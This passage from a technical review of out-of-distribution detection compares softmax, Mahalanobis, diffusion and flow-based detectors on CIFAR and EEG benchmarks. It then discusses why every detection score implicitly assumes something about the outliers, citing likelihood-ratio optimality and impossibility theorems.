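| Maximum softmax probability | Classifier | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.856 |
| Energy | Classifier | 0.862 | 0.916 | 0.849 | 0.809 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Classifier | 0.830 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.772 |
| EigenScore | Pixel-space diffusion | 0.880 | 0.810 | 0.756 | 0.873 |
| Projection Regret | Pixel-space diffusion | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.910 | – |
| LMD | Pixel-space diffusion | 0.607 | 0.992 | – | 0.834 |
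| DiffPath | Pixel-space diffusion | 0.590 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.897 |
| Two-threshold test | Pixel-space diffusion | 0.560 | 0.944 | – | 0.648 |

On CIFAR-100, the softmax score beats every pixel-space detector in the table, most of them by a wide margin. EigenScore comes within 0.005 of it, and DUO, which is not in the table, scored 0.876 in its developers' own test. The best generative detectors therefore nearly match the simplest classifier score on this pair, but stronger discriminative detectors do better. In OpenOOD, nearest neighbours averaged 0.906 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and outlier exposure averaged 0.948.

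A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a practical threshold. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the softmax-score detector also accepted 60% of CIFAR-100 images and 54% of SVHN images.

LMD and Projection Regret are better than the classifiers on SVHN, with AUROCs of about 0.99 against 0.916 for the softmax score and 0.957 for the Mahalanobis distance. SVHN's house numbers look so different from CIFAR-10 images that the diffusion model reconstructs them badly. Both detectors do much worse on CIFAR-100. Its images share backgrounds and textures with CIFAR-10, so the model can reconstruct many of them well.

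With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the classifiers' results are weaker and less consistent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Textures | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.741 | 0.784 | 0.719 | 0.632 |
| Energy | 0.754 | 0.852 | 0.764 | 0.451 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.483 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.282 |
| EigenScore | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.627 | 0.427 |
| Projection Regret | 0.577 | 0.945 | 0.910 | – |
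| LMD | 0.568 | 0.985 | – | 0.595 |
| DiffPath | 0.483 | 0.724 | 0.761 | 0.887 |
| Two-threshold test | 0.791 | 0.945 | – | 0.902 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranks most faces as more typical than CIFAR-100 images. At the usual 95% threshold, it accepted 99.8% of the faces, and the softmax score accepted 97.9%. Bhuyan suggests that a model with a separate Gaussian for each of 100 classes is too fragmented to separate faces from objects. But CIFAR-100 has classes for babies, boys, girls, men and women, so a celebrity's face is not clearly a new kind of object, and treating it as a familiar person may be consistent with the classifier's training labels.

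DiffPath scored 0.887 on faces, but its diffusion model was trained on CelebA itself. The two-threshold test did well on faces without that advantage. It also has the highest score on CIFAR-10 images, 0.791, which is surprising because the flow-based version reached only 0.491 on the same pair. However, the test's AUROC relies on thresholds chosen with knowledge of the outliers.

### How fair these comparisons are

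Labels give classifiers an advantage on benchmarks like OpenOOD, which counts an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the ID classes. A classifier learns from labels which differences between images separate the classes, while a model of pixels has to treat lighting, background and object shape alike. Labels are not essential, though. Nearest neighbours on features from DINOv2, which was trained without labels, reached 0.976 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

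Pretraining benefits both groups. OpenOOD's softmax score of 0.880 on near-OOD data came from a small classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, so classifiers can match the best pixel-space results on similar data without outside images. LMD and Projection Regret do use outside images, because they compare pictures with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a pretrained classifier's features. Their better results on SVHN are therefore partly due to discriminative features. The other three pixel-space detectors score at most 0.944 on SVHN, which is between the results for the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance.

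Pretraining can also expose a classifier to the classes later used as outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 54 models on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from ImageNet-21K whose classes don't overlap with those of ImageNet-1K. Detection improved sharply for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which had already trained on images like the outliers, although their accuracy on ImageNet-1K hardly changed.

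Bhuyan ran the classifiers but appears to have taken the diffusion results from other papers, sometimes mixing sources within one row. For example, DiffPath's SVHN score is 0.910 with CIFAR-10 as ID data, matching Heng and colleagues' original result, but 0.724 with CIFAR-100, matching the rerun in Javid and colleagues' table. That rerun gives 0.729 with CIFAR-10, so most of the apparent drop between the two ID datasets probably comes from the change of source.

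LMD's row has the same problem. Its scores match the rerun on CelebA, but on SVHN they are much higher than the rerun's 0.821 and 0.748. If the rerun is right, LMD does worse than the softmax score on SVHN with either CIFAR dataset as ID data. The advantage of pixel-space detectors on SVHN would then come mainly from Projection Regret and, with CIFAR-100 as ID data, the two-threshold test.

Many of the results also depend on tuning with OOD examples. OpenOOD selects each detector's settings on validation data that includes outliers. For the CIFAR benchmarks, these outliers come from 20 classes of TinyImageNet, and the rest of TinyImageNet serves as one of the near-OOD test sets, so the two sets share a source but no classes. Tuning can't explain the softmax score's results, because that score has no settings to tune.

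For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues also sorted the test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how well existing detectors performed on them. Nearly all of those detectors use classifiers, so the near-OOD group contains the datasets that are hard for classifier-based detectors, and different datasets might be hard for a generative detector.

Blur from resizing inflated one of Heng and colleagues' results and may also affect these comparisons. Bhuyan enlarges CIFAR images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, which might help explain why several pretrained encoders reached an AUROC of 1.000 on CelebA.

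To avoid this effect, Bomatter and colleagues shrank CelebA to 32 by 32 pixels before testing. They used CIFAR-10 as ID data and the same continuous flow for every single-model score. Raw likelihood scored 0.496 on the faces, typicality 0.421, density of states 0.432, the complexity score 0.615 and their own method, SITN, 0.671. The softmax score also varies, from 0.62 for Grathwohl and colleagues' ordinary classifier to 0.856 in Bhuyan's test, so no single figure is a reliable benchmark for this pair of datasets.

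Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. OpenOOD's main tests consist almost entirely of new classes. Its full-spectrum tests add blurred, restyled and resampled ImageNet images to the ID set, so flagging a blurred dog counts as an error. Bhuyan's tests instead count damaged CIFAR-10 images as OOD. A detector that responds strongly to blur would therefore do well on Bhuyan's tests and badly on OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests.

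Classifier-based detectors can do at least as well as generative ones on corrupted images. On Bhuyan's corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.981 and the softmax score reached 0.915, while SITN averaged 0.85 in its developers' test. The two tests use different sets of corruptions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### What classifier scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that discriminative detectors have a basic flaw that better scores can't fix. A softmax score measures how uncertain the classifier is about the ID class, and a feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different source. Training a classifier to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either of them from an aeroplane.

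They showed this with small classifiers. A network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled photographs of dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks, so no threshold on confidence could have separated the two. Another network recognized aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

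Ordinary images can also make a classifier uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a computer and a cup, so more than one label may be correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. Scores based on the logits separated the two sets with an AUROC of only around 0.6. OOD images can also look like ID images to a classifier. The striped patterns in Textures got about the same confidence as ID images, so the logit scores did little better than guessing.

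These errors affect large models too. In tests of 14 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the softmax score accepted an average of 66.5% of images from three OOD datasets at the usual 95% threshold. The energy score, the largest logit and the entropy of the class probabilities each accepted more than 60%.

The same weakness appeared in text. BART, a language model, had learned from several kinds of writing to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When Li and colleagues gave it sentence pairs based on image captions, every logit score accepted at least 95% of them, about the same as guessing. These pairs have the same three labels as the training data, though, so a model that labels them correctly might not need to flag them.

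For feature distances, the group separated two causes of error:

- The features may not contain the information needed to separate the two datasets. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. Whatever it failed to separate, they counted as irreducible error.
- The features may contain the information but bury it among irrelevant directions. To test this, they kept only the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, choosing the number of directions that worked best.

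Removing the irrelevant directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions depended on the outliers. Directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Choosing the directions this way therefore requires knowing the outliers in advance.

Both kinds of error fall only slowly as models get larger. Even the largest DINOv2 encoder had an irreducible error of more than 0.05 on ImageNet-OOD. This figure is an estimate, since a nonlinear classifier might separate some images that a linear one can't.

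Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies. Combining feature distances with softmax scores helped on Textures but gave no consistent benefit elsewhere. Bayesian methods, which measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, became less useful as the ID training set grew, because more data reduces that uncertainty. With unlimited ID data it would vanish, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

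Adding an explicit class for outliers worked only when the training outliers resembled the test outliers. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of outliers. It then detected bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Outlier exposure had a different drawback. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the 597 outlier classes used in OpenOOD became better at detecting most new classes, though not MNIST digits. But its accuracy on changed images of familiar classes, such as corrupted photographs, fell by more than 10%. Training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images seems to have also made it uncertain about unusual examples of its own classes.

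These experiments show that classifier scores miss some kinds of OOD input, but the scores are still useful. An AUROC of 0.95 on near-OOD data means that label uncertainty and unfamiliarity often occur together, at least when the ID data has several varied classes and the training outliers suit the test. The three-class and two-class networks are deliberately extreme cases, since a network with so few classes needs to learn very little about its images. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes for supervised detectors. They also criticize generative detectors, for different reasons.

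### A benchmark of altered brain recordings

The two kinds of detector differ more clearly on electroencephalography (EEG) data, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) uses EEG datasets from two hospitals. In TUAB, neurologists labelled recordings from more than 2,300 people as normal or abnormal. CAUEEG contains recordings from 1,122 people who are healthy or have mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

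For each dataset, they trained a classifier with the labels and a continuous flow without them. They then altered test recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital, such as using the wrong sampling rate, mixing up the electrodes, measuring voltages against a different reference, or filtering out some frequencies. Each altered recording is paired with its original, so the alteration is the only difference between the ID and OOD data.

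The table shows AUROC on TUAB for the strongest version of each change, except for the reference, where it shows one of the three versions.

| Change | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
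| Bipolar reference | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Low frequencies removed | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| High frequencies removed | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

Only SITN detected all five changes reliably. The softmax score was close to guessing on most of them, and ODIN and ASH, two other scores that use the classifier's outputs, were not much better. The Mahalanobis distance detected shuffled channels and changed references fairly well, but it ranked recordings without low frequencies as more ordinary than unaltered ones. It is therefore a partial exception to Bomatter and Gouk's conclusion that discriminative methods are unsuitable for detecting such changes.

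Generative scores also need correction here. Recordings without high frequencies are smoother, and raw likelihood ranked nearly all of them above the unaltered recordings (AUROC 0.016). As with images, the flow gave its highest likelihoods to the simplest inputs, completely flat signals. Typicality and DoSE fixed this failure but did little better than chance when the low frequencies were missing.

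SITN is the researchers' own method, which is a reason for some caution. It beat typicality and DoSE by a wide margin on TUAB, but on CAUEEG DoSE did slightly better than SITN on changed references, the stronger channel shuffles and the strongest removal of high frequencies. Weak changes were also harder to detect, and SITN scored only 0.604 on TUAB when the filter removed just the frequencies below 2 hertz.

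Generative detectors could outperform the classifier's scores even with little training data. When Bomatter and Gouk reduced the training data to 125 two-second segments from 25 people, SITN still detected the doubled sampling rate better than any discriminative score in that test.

They also measured whether detection prevents wrong diagnoses. The classifier was right on 80.5% of unaltered TUAB recordings. When half the test recordings had the wrong sampling rate, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, so it was right on only about 54.5% of the altered ones. The table shows the results when the system could decline to answer. They set SITN's threshold with a target of rejecting 1% of ID recordings, and the softmax filter rejected cases whose estimated chance of a correct answer was below 60%.

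| Filter | Answered, unaltered only | Accuracy, unaltered only | Answered, mixed | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

These figures imply that SITN let through about 0.5% of the altered recordings. The softmax filter let through about 90% of them, slightly more than the share of unaltered recordings it let through. But on unaltered recordings, the softmax filter was far better than SITN at finding cases the classifier would get wrong. The results agree with Li and colleagues' argument that the softmax score measures uncertainty about the label, and they show that the score can be useful alongside a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

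Bomatter and Gouk offer two reasons why discriminative detectors do so much better on benchmarks like OpenOOD. Some methods on these benchmarks train on outliers, and most of the tests use new classes. The type of test seems more important, because the softmax detector scored 0.880 on OpenOOD without training on outliers. The EEG alterations don't change the patient's diagnosis, so they are covariate shifts, which would not count as OOD under the usual definition in image research. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where caution may require a model to reject any input that differs from its training data.

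The benchmark doesn't test the strongest kind of discriminative detector. Its classifiers are small and are trained on only two or three classes, whereas the best image detectors use features from large pretrained networks. A nearest-neighbour detector that uses features from a large EEG model might do much better.

Most of the changes are also artificial, though one small experiment used real differences between people. Bomatter and Gouk trained the models on recordings from one of nine people who had imagined moving their left or right hand, then tested them on new recordings from all nine. Only SITN clearly separated the training participant from the other eight. The classifier did considerably worse on six of those eight. Its accuracy fell below chance on one of the six, yet that person's recordings ranked among the three most familiar by softmax score.

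## Why every correction assumes something about the outliers

The best score depends on where the outliers come from. SITN detects a wrong sampling rate that a softmax score misses, but the softmax score separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than nearly every pixel-space detector. A score computed from in-distribution data alone therefore relies on a guess about the outliers.

### The best possible score

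Suppose that an input comes either from an ID density $p_{\text{in}}$ or from one particular OOD density $p_{\text{out}}$, and that we know both. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the likelihood ratio

$$\text{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

A detector that flags inputs with a high ratio catches the largest possible share of outliers at every false-alarm rate, so no other score can have a higher AUROC. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes, this holds whether the outliers are new classes, corrupted images or images from another domain. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reach the same ranking through Bayes' theorem. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs are outliers, then

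$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,\text{LR}(x)}{\alpha\,\text{LR}(x) + 1 - \alpha}$$

which rises with the ratio.

The ID density is only the denominator of the ratio, but some people still believe it is enough by itself. For example, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes density estimation on the training set as the best possible detection method in theory.

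Li and colleagues give an example in which even the exact ID density is not the best score. ID values come from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and OOD values from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$, so the best detector flags large values. Its AUROC is the probability that a random OOD value $Y$ exceeds a random ID value $X$. The difference $Y - X$ is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.921$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

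Thresholding the true ID density instead flags values far from zero in either direction. It ranks the pair correctly when $|Y| > |X|$, which happens when $Y - X$ and $Y + X$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921. The AUROC is therefore $0.921^2 + 0.079^2 \approx 0.855$. A density threshold that accepts 95% of ID values also accepts 48% of OOD values, compared with 36% for the ratio.

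The density does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same score. A value of 2 is about 7 times as probable under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution, but a value of −2 is about 400 times as probable under the ID distribution.

A wrong model of the ID data can detect outliers better than the true one. If the model is $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$, the likelihood of ID data is highest at $\mu = 0$, but Li and colleagues point out that detection keeps improving as $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity. Most of the gain comes by $\mu = -1$, where the AUROC is 0.919 and the average log-likelihood of ID data is only 0.5 nats lower than at $\mu = 0$. But this gain depends on the outliers lying on the positive side. The table shows how each score performs when they lie on the negative side.

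| Score | AUROC, outliers from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ | AUROC, outliers from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True ID density | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Density of $\mathcal{N}(-1,1)$ | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Ratio designed for outliers from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

### When density is the best score

Thresholding the ID density is optimal when the ratio depends on the input only through $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and falls as $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ rises. Järve and colleagues use this condition to work out which outliers suit a density score. If $\text{LR}(x) = g(p_{\text{in}}(x))$ for some function $g$, then

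$$p_{\text{out}}(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,g(p_{\text{in}}(x))$$

Any two inputs with the same ID density must therefore have the same OOD density. The values −2 and 2 in the example violate this condition because their OOD densities differ by a factor of about 3,000.

A constant OOD density satisfies the condition. The ratio is then proportional to $1/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, so ranking inputs by ID density gives the same order as the best score. Bishop had already shown that thresholding density is the right decision rule for uniform outliers. Järve and colleagues extend this result to the whole ranking, and so to AUROC.

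A density score is also optimal for some non-uniform outliers. With ID data from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, these include outliers from a wider Gaussian with the same centre, such as $\mathcal{N}(0,4)$. For a narrower one, such as $\mathcal{N}(0,0.25)$, the ratio of outlier density to ID density rises with the ID density, so the score ranks inputs in the reverse of the correct order. Zhang and Wischik use an example of this kind to argue that the results on SVHN are not a paradox. In their view, low density is a reasonable sign that a point is extreme for its own distribution, but it does not show that the point came from another one.

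The assumption of uniform outliers also appears in feature space. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) scales feature vectors to length one and derives the Mahalanobis distance as the optimal test, assuming that each ID class is Gaussian and that outliers are spread evenly over the unit sphere. With several classes, the result is only approximate, because the distance uses only the nearest class while the ID density sums over all of them.

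### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

An image can be stored as pixel values or in any other form from which the pixel values can be recovered. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data and a perfect model should give the same answer for every such form. Density does not meet this requirement because, by the change-of-variables formula, it rises where an invertible transformation pushes points together and falls where the transformation spreads them apart.

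A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin. If we describe the same points by their distance $r$ from the origin and a set of angles, the density gains a factor of $r^{3071}$. It is then zero at the origin and highest at a distance of about 55.4, near which almost all samples lie. A detector that flags low-density points would therefore rank the origin as the least suspicious point in the original coordinates and the most suspicious in the new ones, although the distribution is the same.

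Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible transformation can produce almost any ranking of points by density. Suppose the true density $p(x)$ is positive everywhere on a convex region, and choose any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Some invertible transformation then gives every point $x$ a density of $s(x)$. It only needs to stretch or compress one coordinate by a factor of $p(x)/s(x)$.

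Typicality tests have the same weakness, because another transformation makes the distribution uniform, with a density of 1 everywhere, so every input passes the test. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can even swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a flow's latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian, their density or typicality may not identify outliers.

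To show that ordinary pixels can have this problem too, Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which nearly all pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much volume in colour space as the white ones, so the two groups have about the same density. A density threshold or a typicality test would flag only the dark grey pixels, which look almost the same as the black ones.

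The likelihood ratio does not change with the coordinates, because the same factor multiplies both densities and cancels. In coordinates where the outliers are uniform, the density of the ID data is therefore proportional to $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ in the original coordinates. In the example with outliers from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, replacing $x$ with $\Phi(x-2)$ makes the outliers uniform between 0 and 1 and raises the AUROC of the true ID density from 0.855 to 0.921. Such coordinates exist for many distributions, and Järve and colleagues suspect that they always exist, but finding them requires knowing how the outliers are distributed.

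Zhang and colleagues, who blame the failure of raw likelihood on model error, object that no transformation can give positive density to an input that had none. If SVHN house numbers have zero density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model would detect them in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would give every input positive density. That density could still be extremely small for a house number, so only an extreme transformation would raise it above the density of a CIFAR-10 image. The coordinate argument shows that density needs a further assumption to guarantee detection, but pixel coordinates may not be the cause of the failure on SVHN.

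The proof also requires continuous inputs, because relabelling discrete values doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note, however, that choices such as how to split text into tokens can have a similar effect.

### No detector works for all outliers

The scores in the Gaussian example gained accuracy on one side by losing it on the other. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general limit. Let $\phi(x)$ be any score of a single input, and let $P$ be the ID distribution. If different inputs can share a score, some distribution $Q$ differs from $P$ but gives exactly the same distribution of scores, so a detector that uses $\phi$ can do no better than guessing on $Q$.

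The proof constructs $Q$ in two steps:

1. Draw a score from the distribution of scores that ID inputs receive.
2. Choose an input with that score, but with different probabilities from those under $P$.

Any threshold then flags the same share of inputs from $P$ and $Q$, so the AUROC is 0.5 even if the score uses a perfect model of $P$.

For a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the log-density depends only on the distance from the centre. Zhang and colleagues move every sample onto a diagonal line without changing that distance. In-distribution samples almost never fall on this line, but the moved points have the same distribution of log-densities as the originals, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can detect them.

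Testing batches does not remove the limit entirely. Nalisnick and colleagues show that their typicality test detects outliers if the batch is large enough, except when the outliers' typical set lies inside the model's typical set. The average log-likelihood of a batch drawn from the diagonal line has the same distribution as that of an ID batch.

The theorem doesn't show that users would encounter the outliers a score fails to detect. A distribution built to defeat a particular score may be very artificial, though CIFAR-100 nearly defeats the scores of many models trained on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which outliers matter, because comparing scores means little otherwise.

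Learning theory makes some of these conditions more precise. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether a detector trained only on ID data can approach the best possible performance as the amount of data grows. No training method can guarantee this if ID and OOD data may overlap in any way, and in some settings none can even without overlap. They also find conditions under which it is possible, which fit cases where OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both class and style. They conclude that no single algorithm is likely to work everywhere.

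Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen one of the negative results. They show that detection can remain impossible even when the in-distribution (ID) and OOD distributions don't overlap and the amount of training data needed is allowed to vary from one distribution to another. This is because any finite sample fits infinitely many ID distributions, and a point between the training points could be ID under one and OOD under another.

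Detection becomes possible if a known minimum distance separates all ID inputs from all OOD inputs. A detector can then safely accept anything within that distance of a training example, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible if the ID and OOD data don't overlap and the density of either can't change too abruptly. They suggest that real data and benchmarks may have such properties, which would explain why detectors work better in practice than the negative results imply.

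### Better density models can detect worse

If the best score is a ratio, improving only the model of the ID density may not improve detection. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model whose density is proportional to $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$, where such a density exists. This density usually differs from the true ID density, but ranking inputs by their likelihood under it gives the best possible order for detection.

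Li and colleagues looked for this effect in real models. They fitted the density model behind the Mahalanobis distance to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually moved its covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The likelihood of ID test images fell, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

A likely reason is that the fitted matrix heavily weights directions in which ID features hardly vary, and these directions may not distinguish the new classes. Using the identity matrix is therefore also a guess about the outliers, and it may work less well on other datasets.

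The second experiment used RealNVP flows of different sizes, trained on CelebA, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on test faces detected outliers poorly. As the likelihood improved, AUROC rose and then fell, so improving the likelihood beyond a certain point can make detection worse.

The third experiment used a Diffusion Transformer, a much larger image generator trained on ImageNet. As an outlier score, its training loss worked fairly well on the wildlife photographs in iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model could accurately restore noisy pictures of textures even though it was not trained on them.

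These results are consistent with the finding by Järve and colleagues that a diffusion model far outperforms a single Gaussian on CIFAR-10 features. A better fit can improve detection, but Li and colleagues show that it doesn't always do so.

A detailed density can be the wrong thing to model. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of every breed gives a dog breed, on average, one hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, so dogs look more suspicious than cats. This doesn't help someone who wants to detect other species. A model with only two categories, dogs and cats, would suit that purpose better, but choosing the categories requires knowing which differences matter.

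Typicality tests involve a similar choice, because whether an input looks typical depends on which property the test measures. In 3,072 dimensions, a vector of zeros has a very unusual length for a standard Gaussian sample, but the average of its entries is ordinary. A vector of ones has an ordinary length, but its average is about 55 standard deviations from zero.

### The assumption behind each score

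Zhang and Wischik interpret many detectors as likelihood ratios in which a substitute, or proxy, replaces the unknown OOD density. For a score $S(x)$ that is higher for more ordinary inputs, one such proxy is

$$p_{\text{proxy}}(x) \propto p_{\text{in}}(x)\,e^{-S(x)}$$

provided that the right-hand side has a finite total. Raw likelihood has $S(x) = \log p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which makes the proxy constant. The complexity score gives $2^{-L(x)}$, where $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed file in bits. For a detector that flags inputs when the entropy $H$ of the classifier's class probabilities is high, the proxy is $p_{\text{in}}(x)\,e^{H(x)}$. Zhang and Wischik know of no work on what samples from this last distribution would look like.

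Corrections to generative detectors can use constant densities, auxiliary outliers, background models, compressors or classifier entropy. Another correction divides the detector's likelihood by that of a model limited to small patches, on the assumption that ID and OOD images share local features. The table lists the assumptions behind the other corrections.

| Score | Where the proxy places the outliers | Outliers that do not fit |
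|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | Evenly over the input space | Simple images, such as house numbers |
| Ratio to a model of perturbed ID data | Among inputs with familiar backgrounds but damaged patterns | Inputs that differ only in their background |
| Ratio to a model of web images | Among ordinary web images | Inputs unlike either training set |
| Outlier exposure | Near the auxiliary outliers | Outliers unlike the auxiliary ones |
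| Ratio to a pretrained language model | In ordinary human language | Deliberately misspelled spam |
| Complexity score | Mostly among images with small files | Images more detailed than the ID data |
| Likelihood and local dimension | Where either value is unusually low | Images with similar values of both |
| Typicality | Where the likelihood is unusually high or low | Images with ordinary likelihoods |
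| Ensemble variance | Where separately trained models disagree | Images on which all the models make the same error |
| Likelihood regret | Where the encoder fits poorly but could improve | Images that the encoder already fits well |
| Diffusion reconstruction | Where the denoiser restores images poorly | Images that are easier to restore than ID images |
| Density on learned features | Evenly over the feature space | Changes that barely affect the features |
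| Classifier entropy | Where the classifier is uncertain | New classes that it labels confidently |

Corrections that train without OOD data still assume something about the outliers. Bomatter and colleagues describe likelihood regret as a special case of a likelihood ratio that needs no OOD data, but it relies on the encoder having more room to improve on outliers. The ensemble score instead relies on its models disagreeing about outliers. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues for using several models because many density models fit the same training data plausibly, so a single model's likelihoods for outliers deserve little trust.

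Zhang and Wischik argue that likelihood ratios are a principled method rather than patches for a failed one. This is a fair defence of the ratio form, but the formula can express almost any score as a ratio with some proxy, so it can't show which score will work on new data. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose a proxy that works for many kinds of outlier. They suggest that real auxiliary images work better than altered ID images because the real ones resemble the test outliers more closely.

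### Why discriminative detectors still lead

All these limits also apply to discriminative detectors. Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers any score of a single input, including a softmax probability or a feature distance, and Fang and colleagues' results cover classifiers directly. Zhang and colleagues add that a classifier must extrapolate when an input is unlike its training data. Even the true class probabilities are undefined where the ID density is zero.

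Some discriminative detectors use the ratio explicitly. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) estimates it from the features at each position in an image, without modelling the two densities separately. The true OOD density would have to cover every class missing from the training data, so the method uses auxiliary outliers as a proxy.

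Discriminative detectors' lead on standard benchmarks must therefore come from better assumptions about the outliers in those tests. Class labels are one source of these assumptions, because the outliers are mostly from new classes, which tend to differ from the in-distribution classes in the same ways that the in-distribution classes differ from one another.

In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) use a graph of training images to analyse how in-distribution (ID) labels help detect outliers. Without labels, the graph connects altered copies of the same image. Labels add connections between images of the same class, which changes the features learned from the graph. Du and colleagues prove that labels help most when the outliers are close to the ID data, among other conditions.

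For example, a network trained without labels on two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx, may give Scottish Folds nearly the same features as those breeds, and labels can help separate them. Dogs may already be easy to separate without labels. In experiments with CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels improved AUROC by 12.3% on near-OOD data and 6.06% on far-OOD data. This matches the benchmark results, where pixel-space detectors perform worst on near-OOD data. The theory is about whether a linear classifier could separate ID from OOD features, so it doesn't guarantee that a score fitted only to ID data will separate them.

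Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, show how learning without labels can fail completely. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the training task depends only on $x_1$. A representation that keeps only what the task needs contains no information about $x_2$. If the ID classes differ only in $x_2$, no detector using this representation can recognize a new class. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness. In one example, a network trained without labels on faces made little use of the eyebrows and mouth, so it could not detect unfamiliar expressions.

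They argue that standard benchmarks can hide this failure because the ID and OOD images come from different datasets, which also differ in ways unrelated to the labels. Their alternative, adjacent OOD detection, randomly divides the classes of a single dataset into ID and OOD groups. Existing detectors that learn without labels failed under the conditions the theory predicts.

The theorem assumes that a network discards everything irrelevant to its task. A density model of pixels must model the whole image, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the model's likelihood combines information from every pixel, and the few pixels that show an expression or the shape of an object may hardly affect the total.

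Labels stop helping when outliers differ from the training data only in features independent of the labels. A classifier is trained to predict the labels, so it can discard these features, such as the sampling rate of a brain recording. A generative model is trained to model the whole signal, so its task doesn't make the sampling rate irrelevant, but its likelihood still needs the right correction.

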